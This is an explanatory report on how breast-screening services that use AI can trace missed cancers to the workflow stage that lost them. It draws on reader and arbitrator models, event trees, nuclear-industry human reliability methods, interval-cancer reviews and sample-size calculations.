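Predictions about a new version of the machine assume that readers will respond to its right and wrong answers as they did before, but they may rely on it more. *Automated decision aids* reports an experiment in which an aid that was right 95% of the time affected people's choices more than one that was right 75% of the time. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when an AI gave a confident prediction.

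In the example, reducing the machine's error rate on difficult cancers to a tenth of its original value lowers the field miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%. That gain would disappear if readers became less careful and missed 59% of the difficult cancers that the machine marked correctly, instead of 40%.

Strigini and colleagues thought that readers might not notice such an improvement, because both cancers and unmarked cancers are rare. At the rates in the earlier table, a reader who judges 5,000 examinations a year would see about 60 women with cancer. With the field mix, the machine would be wrong about six or seven of these women before the improvement and about four afterwards, and the reader might never learn of some of these errors. But false marks appear every day, so an update that changes their number could alter readers' trust much sooner.

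Experience may not teach readers when to distrust the tool either. According to the handbook chapter, they learn to recognise its failures most easily on the kinds of case they judge well themselves, where they need its help least.

*Predicting readers' diagnostic accuracy with a new CAD algorithm* (2011) tested a prediction of this type on chest X-rays. It used readers' results with an old tool to forecast their results with a new one. The forecast accounted for each tumour's visibility, whether the reader had found it unaided and whether the tool had marked it. The new tool detected 62.5% of the cancers, compared with 44.2% for the old one. The researchers predicted that readers' sensitivity would rise from 60.2% to 62.1%, but it reached only 60.3%. The difference between forecast and result could be due to chance, but readers' sensitivity barely changed despite the large improvement in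 the tool.

Agarwal and colleagues' method accurately predicted the results of new arrangements without a detailed model of behaviour. But *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the method assumes a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability implied by the AI's output. That assumption typically fails when the person and the AI draw on overlapping information, as they do when both examine the same mammogram.

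### Adding a second reader and an arbitrator

Strigini and colleagues modelled one reader and left workflows with two for later work. To extend their model to a service that arbitrates disagreements, the reader's miss rate in each class can be replaced by the miss rate of the whole workflow:

P(workflow misses) = P(both readers miss) + P(readers disagree) × P(arbitrator dismisses)

A service has to calculate this separately for cancers the machine gets right and for those it gets wrong. The difference between the two results is the workflow's importance index.

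Suppose two readers both see the machine's marks and have the miss rates in the example, and an arbitrator recalls 80% of the cancers on which they disagree. Suppose also that the readers' errors are independent within each class, given the machine's output.

| | Misses in the field | Misses with a perfect machine | Share of misses that a perfect machine would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 18.9% | 16.6% | 12% |
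| Two readers and an arbitrator | 11.2% | 8.7% | 23% |

The second reader and the arbitrator prevent many misses, but mostly when the machine is right. When the machine leaves a difficult cancer unmarked, each reader misses it 90% of the time. Both therefore miss it 81% of the time, and in those cases the arbitrator never sees it. The importance index for difficult cancers rises from 0.50 for one reader to 0.59 for the workflow. Two people who use the same machine therefore protect against its errors less than their separate miss rates suggest.

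If AI replaces the second reader, the remaining reader does not see its output but the arbitrator does. Let *h* be the reader's miss rate in a class. Under a rule that sends only disagreements to arbitration:

- when the AI is right, P(workflow misses) = *h* × P(arbitrator dismisses a flag from the AI alone)
- when the AI is wrong, P(workflow misses) = *h* + (1 − *h*) × P(arbitrator dismisses a flag from the reader alone)

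In the earlier example, where the reader and the AI each missed 30% of cancers, the workflow missed about 20% when the arbitrator dismissed a fifth of the cancers on which they disagreed. A perfect AI would reduce that to 6%, the cancers that the reader overlooked and the arbitrator dismissed.

The lowest possible miss rate now depends heavily on how the arbitrator treats the AI's findings. If arbitrators dismissed 75% of all cancers that only the AI had flagged, roughly the share that London's arbitrators dismissed among cancers diagnosed later, the workflow would miss about 29% of cancers. Even with a perfect AI, it would miss 22.5%, only slightly less than the 23.4% missed by two people without AI.

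## Tracing missed disease to the stage that lost it

A screening workflow can miss a cancer at several stages, and the remedy depends on which one. Better arbitration cannot help a woman whom no reader flagged. If a reader did flag her but the arbitrators dismissed the flag, better software would be of little use. An event tree shows how many cancers are missed at each stage, starting with a person who has the disease and branching wherever there are two possible outcomes.

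### Building an event tree

For breast screening with AI as a gate, the tree for a woman with cancer has five branching points.

1. The service takes images of her breasts, or she does not attend.
2. The software can read the images, or it cannot and people read them without it.
3. The gate passes the images to the readers, or clears them.
4. At least one reader flags her, or none does.
5. The arbitrators uphold the flag, or dismiss it.

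The probability at each point applies only to women who reach that point. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the share of women who follow it, and adding the shares for all the paths that end in "not recalled" gives the miss rate.

Images that the software cannot read follow a separate path with its own miss rate. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the 49.2% sensitivity excludes the 8.7% of women whose examinations the software could not read. If cancer was as common among these women as among the rest, and two people read their images with the human arm's sensitivity of 48.0%, the sensitivity of the whole service would be 91.3% × 49.2% + 8.7% × 48.0% = 49.1%.

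Published sensitivities also exclude women who do not attend screening. If 30% of women with cancer did not attend, a workflow with a sensitivity of 75% would recall 52.5% of all women with cancer. The tree can also continue past recall, because assessment clinics sometimes miss a cancer. The Dutch study *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* counts a diagnosis as delayed if it comes more than three months after the first assessment.

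The next table applies the tree to 100 cancers from the earlier example with two human readers. The gate clears four of them, three of which the readers would have missed anyway.

| Path | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate clears the images | – | 4.0 |
| No reader flags the woman | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Arbitrator dismisses the flag | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Woman recalled | 76.6 | 75.6 |

With the gate, the workflow misses 24.4 cancers, four of them at the gate according to the event tree. Removing the gate would reduce the number missed by only one. An event tree shows the stage at which a cancer was missed, but fixing that stage may not be enough for the workflow to detect it.

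### Where the London workflows lost cancers

The London study followed 723 women with cancer through both workflows, so its counts fit the last two branching points.

| | Two people | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| No reader flagged the woman | 320 (44.3%) | 250 (34.6%) |
| Arbitrators dismissed the flag | 56 (7.7%) | 117 (16.2%) |
| Woman recalled | 347 (48.0%) | 356 (49.2%) |
| Share of misses that passed through arbitration | 15% | 32% |

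Replacing a reader with AI hardly changed the number of misses, but it doubled the share that passed through arbitration.

Arbitration's share of the misses depends on how long the follow-up lasts. Arbitrators lost 24 of the 27 cancers that the service had originally found and the AI workflow missed. Among next-round cancers, 155 of the 216 misses were never flagged. Leaving out next-round cancers raises arbitration's share from 32% to 37% with AI, and from 15% to 25% with two people.

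### Why these are not all human errors

Strigini and colleagues count any wrong decision as a failure, even if the image was so misleading that no better decision was possible. The London figures use the same definition, so they include cancers that nobody could have seen at the time.

The English guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening*, estimates that about 80% of them were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% had signs that most readers would have detected. If the 136 interval cancers in London followed this pattern, only about ten were clear reading errors. The AI marked the right place in 16% of the 136, not far below the 20% expected to have any visible sign, although the cancers it marked may not be the ones with visible signs.

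Arbitrators dismissed 117 cancers, or 32% of all the misses. The AI had flagged 93 of these cancers, and only the human reader had flagged the other 24. In 36 cases, the AI had marked only the wrong place. Arbitration's share of the misses falls to 22% if those cases count as unflagged. The AI had marked a cancer correctly in 48 cases, or 13% of all the misses. The published results do not show whether the flag pointed to the cancer in the remaining 33. Arbitrators therefore dismissed a correctly located cancer in between 13% and 22% of the misses.

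A visible cancer can fail to prompt a recall for different reasons. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* distinguishes misperception, where the radiologist does not see the lesion, from misinterpretation, where a radiologist, alone or in a consensus meeting, sees it but judges it harmless. Poor positioning or image quality can also hide a cancer so that even a careful reader cannot find it.

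### What a perfect component would save

Another way to assess a stage is to calculate how many misses would disappear if it never made an error. This is its risk reduction:

risk reduction = present miss rate − miss rate if the component were perfect

The idea comes from nuclear safety, where Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined a "risk reduction worth" to help set priorities. They also wanted to measure how much a feature helps keep the risk at its present level. One way to do that is to calculate the risk if the feature always failed.

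The table applies both ideas to the earlier example of a person, an AI and a strict arbitrator. That workflow has a sensitivity of 73.2%, so it misses 26.8% of cancers.

| Component | Misses if it were perfect | Risk reduction | Misses if it failed on every cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 12.0% | 14.8 points | 58.0% |
| AI | 12.0% | 14.8 points | 58.0% |
| Arbitrator | 14.0% | 12.8 points | 46.0% |

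The 12.0% comes from a case in which the AI flags every cancer. The human reader agrees on 70% of them, and the service recalls those women. The other 30% go to the arbitrator, who dismisses four in ten, or 12% of all cancers. When the AI also misses some cancers, a perfect arbitrator would lose only the 14% that neither reader flagged.

The three risk reductions add up to 42.4 points, although the workflow misses only 26.8%, so they are not shares of blame that can be added. The sum is higher because many misses require more than one failure and are counted more than once. For example, if only the AI flags a cancer and the arbitrator dismisses it, a better human reader or a better arbitrator could have prevented the miss.

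The share of misses due to human error depends on which improvements are assumed. If the reader and the arbitrator were both perfect, the workflow would miss nothing, so human error contributes to every miss. But a perfect AI would prevent 55% of the misses even if the people performed no better, and only people can prevent the other 45%. A service could report the share as a range from 45% to 100% and state the improvements assumed at each end.

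A rough version of the same calculation is possible for London. If arbitrators had upheld every flag on a cancer, sensitivity would have risen from 49.2% to 65.4%, or to about 60% if the 36 cancers marked in the wrong place were still missed. If the AI had instead flagged every cancer and arbitrators had dismissed its flags at the same rates as in the study (4% for cancers the service had originally found and 76% for those found later), sensitivity would have been about 59%. Better arbitration and better software would then raise sensitivity by about the same amount, although arbitrators would probably change their behaviour if the AI never missed a cancer.

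Engineers use several other measures of this kind. Haugen and Rausand list six in *Risk Assessment*. An advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, that these measures give different insights depending on how they are defined. In the example, the AI and the human reader have the same risk reduction, but a service can replace or switch off only one of them.

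### Methods from the nuclear industry

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors in a task and how much those errors add to the risk of an accident. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, examined 35 tools for Britain's safety regulator and judged 17 potentially useful for hazardous industries. Two of the best known are the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) and the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART).

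An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small steps and looks up a standard error probability for each one. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for performance-shaping factors, conditions such as stress, time pressure and equipment design that affect how likely errors are. Next, the analyst allows for dependence, since a person who makes one error may be more likely to make another. Finally, the analyst puts the steps into an event tree and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure.

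This structure suits screening well, but the usual shortcut of adding the probabilities of the separate failures does not. Adding them gives a good approximation when every error probability is 1% or less. In the London workflow with AI, 34.6% of cancers went unflagged and arbitrators dismissed 24.7% of those flagged. The sum of these figures is 59.3%, but the true miss rate was 50.8%.

The dependence between readers' misses in screening is also much too strong for a small correction to account for. In the earlier example, each human reader misses 30% of all cancers, but the second misses 63% of those the first missed, even though neither influences the other.

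HEART is quicker to use. The analyst chooses a general type of task, takes its standard error probability and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* gives the formula for each multiplier:

multiplier = 1 + (maximum effect − 1) × share of that effect judged to apply

HPOG's briefing note *Human reliability analysis* gives an average failure probability of 16% for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill. Time pressure can multiply this by up to 11. If an analyst judges that a tenth of the effect applies to screening readers, the probability rises to 32%, and if half applies, it rises to 96%. At full effect the result is 176%, which the method treats as certain failure.

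A reader's results vary too much between cases for a single error rate to be useful. In the model by Strigini and colleagues, the same reader misses 14% of easy cancers that the machine has marked and 90% of difficult ones that it has not. The reader also has a different error rate on healthy women. Strigini and colleagues say their approach differs from most human reliability methods because it focuses on whether the person and the machine fail on the same cases.

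*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes further difficulties that AI adds. Existing methods can treat AI as part of the equipment, but their standard values come from work done without it. People may also come to rely on the software gradually, which keeps changing how likely they are to step in when it fails. If the software changes, the analysis can quickly go out of date. Skogstad and colleagues consider past events much easier to analyse, because the outcome and the behaviour of every system are known.

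This favours screening, where readers judge thousands of cases and many of the outcomes eventually become known. A service can measure how often its readers miss cancers instead of using an error probability from another industry. Bell and Holroyd report that an independent test found THERP and HEART reasonably accurate, but accuracy sufficient for ranking industrial hazards is not enough to show that a service's sensitivity has changed by two percentage points.

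Failure mode analysis is more immediately useful. It lists how each step can go wrong, the effect of each failure and how staff would notice it. It works best for faults in the process, such as these three from the studies in Aberdeen and London.

| Failure | Possible effect on a woman with cancer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Images do not reach the AI | She has one reading instead of two | Compare images sent with results received each day |
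| AI scores fall after a change of equipment | The AI no longer flags her | Track the share of examinations flagged on each machine |
| Arbitrators see an opinion but not its location | They overlook the area that worried the reader | Require a marked location with every flag |

The last of these affected 954 women in the London study. Their paperwork gave the original human opinion but not the location of the suspicious area. Leaving them out did not change the study's main conclusions.

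Few, if any, published studies seem to have applied THERP or HEART to reading mammograms or grading retinal photographs. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, found that research on risk-informed methods still concentrates on nuclear reactors. The closest medical uses are in procedures with more clearly defined steps. *Estimating the impact of label design* used HEART to study errors in giving drugs, and *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* mentions its use in radiotherapy. Sujan, Embrey and Huang (2020), in *On the application of Human Reliability Analysis in healthcare*, see opportunities for wider use, but they want clinicians and patients to take part and want researchers to test whether the benefits justify the cost.

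### Reviewing interval cancers

England already has a routine procedure for finding human errors in screening after an interval cancer is diagnosed. At least two reviewers independently examine the earlier screening images, without seeing the diagnostic images, and record anything suspicious. They then look at the diagnostic images to check whether the cancer is where they saw something suspicious. The case counts as "unsatisfactory" only if the earlier images look obviously malignant and all the reviewers would have recalled the woman. If the reviewers disagree, it counts as "satisfactory with learning points".

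Reviewers know that every woman in the set developed cancer, which makes faint signs look more important. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, describe a pilot study that mixed images from past interval cancers into routine reading. Reviewers who knew the images were from interval cancers classed more of them as positive than readers who did not know.

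A British Society of Breast Radiology conference abstract (2018) compared nine readers' original decisions with their own later reviews. In 53 of 85 instances, the reader had returned the woman to routine screening but favoured recall on review. The study included only cancers that reviewers had judged visible in hindsight, so the proportion would be lower among all interval cancers.

*Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reported in 2020 that a national survey had found differences in how screening units classified interval cancers. A unit may therefore record more "missed" cancers simply because its reviewers are stricter.

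A service can use the time of diagnosis to decide which interval cancers to review first. Those diagnosed in the first year after screening are available sooner and are more likely to reveal a reading error. In a Dutch study of 800 interval cancers, cited by Houssami and Hunter, reviewers classed 31% of first-year cancers as missed, compared with 19% of those from the second year.

Reviewers tracing errors in a workflow with AI also need to know what the software and each person did. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists examined the screening images before the diagnostic ones, had access to the original readers' comments and marks, and checked whether the AI had marked the cancer. With that information, a reviewer can place each interval cancer on the event tree.

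Interval cancers are only some of the missed cancers, however. In London, 216 of the 367 cancers that the AI workflow missed were found at the next screening round. English guidance requires a review of next-round cancers only in women who had previously been to an assessment clinic. To find out which cancers its arbitrators dismissed, a service would also have to check next-round cancers against earlier flags.

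### Logging opinions and overrides

A service can build the event tree from its own records if it stores the following for every examination:

- each reader's opinion, the area of concern and the time, with a note of whether AI output was visible
- the AI's version, operating point, score and marks
- the arbitrators' decision and their reason for upholding or dismissing each flag
- the result of any assessment and any later cancer diagnosis

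The London researchers collected much of this information. Each pair of arbitrators rated its suspicion for each breast from 1 to 5, marked any area it recalled, and recorded whether earlier images had changed its decision and whether it was satisfied with the AI's assessment.

The share of AI flags that arbitrators overrule is available immediately and can show a sudden change in behaviour, but it is a poor measure of whether their decisions are right. London's arbitrators overruled the AI about equally often for healthy women and for women later diagnosed with cancer. Their confidence was no better guide, since they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cancers on which they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. The service can use the log to measure errors only after linking it to later diagnoses.

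### Adding known cancers to the worklist

A service can find out at which stage it misses cancers, without years of follow-up, by mixing images of past cancers into ordinary reading, as Evans and colleagues did in their US hospital. It could include cancers that the current AI fails to mark, which a reader might otherwise see only a few times a year. It could also show the same images to some readers with AI output and to others without it, or send an old AI flag to arbitration to see whether the arbitrators uphold it.

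The number of test cases has to stay small. A reader who judges 5,000 examinations a year sees about 60 women with cancer, so adding 50 test cancers would nearly double the number of cancers the reader sees and might make the reader more alert. Yet 50 cases are too few to measure one reader's performance precisely. If the reader misses 30% of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Pooling many readers' results narrows the margin, but only for the kinds of cancer in the test set.

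Staff also have to keep the test cases out of real patients' records and update the AI output whenever the software changes. Readers may recognise a test image if they have seen it before or if it came from a machine the service no longer uses.

### How many cancers reveal a two-point fall

Suppose a service screens 25,000 women a year. At the English rates of about nine screen-detected and three interval cancers per 1,000, 300 of the women will have cancer and the service's sensitivity will be 75%. If sensitivity fell to 73%, the service would miss six more cancers a year. Nobody would notice, because chance alone can move the annual number of cancers found at screening by about 29 in either direction.

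For an 80% chance of detecting a fall between two periods, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cancers needed in each period is approximately:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the sensitivities before and after. For 75% and 73%, the formula gives about 7,500 cancers in each period, and this service would need 25 years per period to reach that number. If it already knew its earlier sensitivity precisely, it would need only the later period, with about 3,700 cancers over 12 years. England as a whole screens enough women to reach 7,500 cancers in less than four months, but the interval cancers among those women would take another three years to appear.

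Testing two workflows on the same women takes far fewer cases than testing them on separate groups, because differences between the groups' cancers don't add to the uncertainty. Warren and colleagues planned for at least 200 cancers at each centre, which gave an 80% chance of showing that any loss of sensitivity was smaller than five percentage points. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of two points would take about 1,250 cancers, more than the 723 in the whole study.

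Measuring the stage where a problem arises also reduces the number of cancers needed to detect it. In the earlier example with a person and an AI, the arbitrator recalls 80% of discordant cancers and the workflow has a sensitivity of 79.6%. If stricter arbitration lowered sensitivity by two points, the arbitrator's recall rate for discordant cancers would have fallen by more than six points, to about 74%. Detecting the change in overall sensitivity would take about 6,600 cancers in each period, but detecting it at arbitration would take about 710 discordant cancers, drawn from about 2,200 cancers overall. One service would take more than seven years to see that many, so services would have to pool their logs to find a problem of this size in time to correct it.
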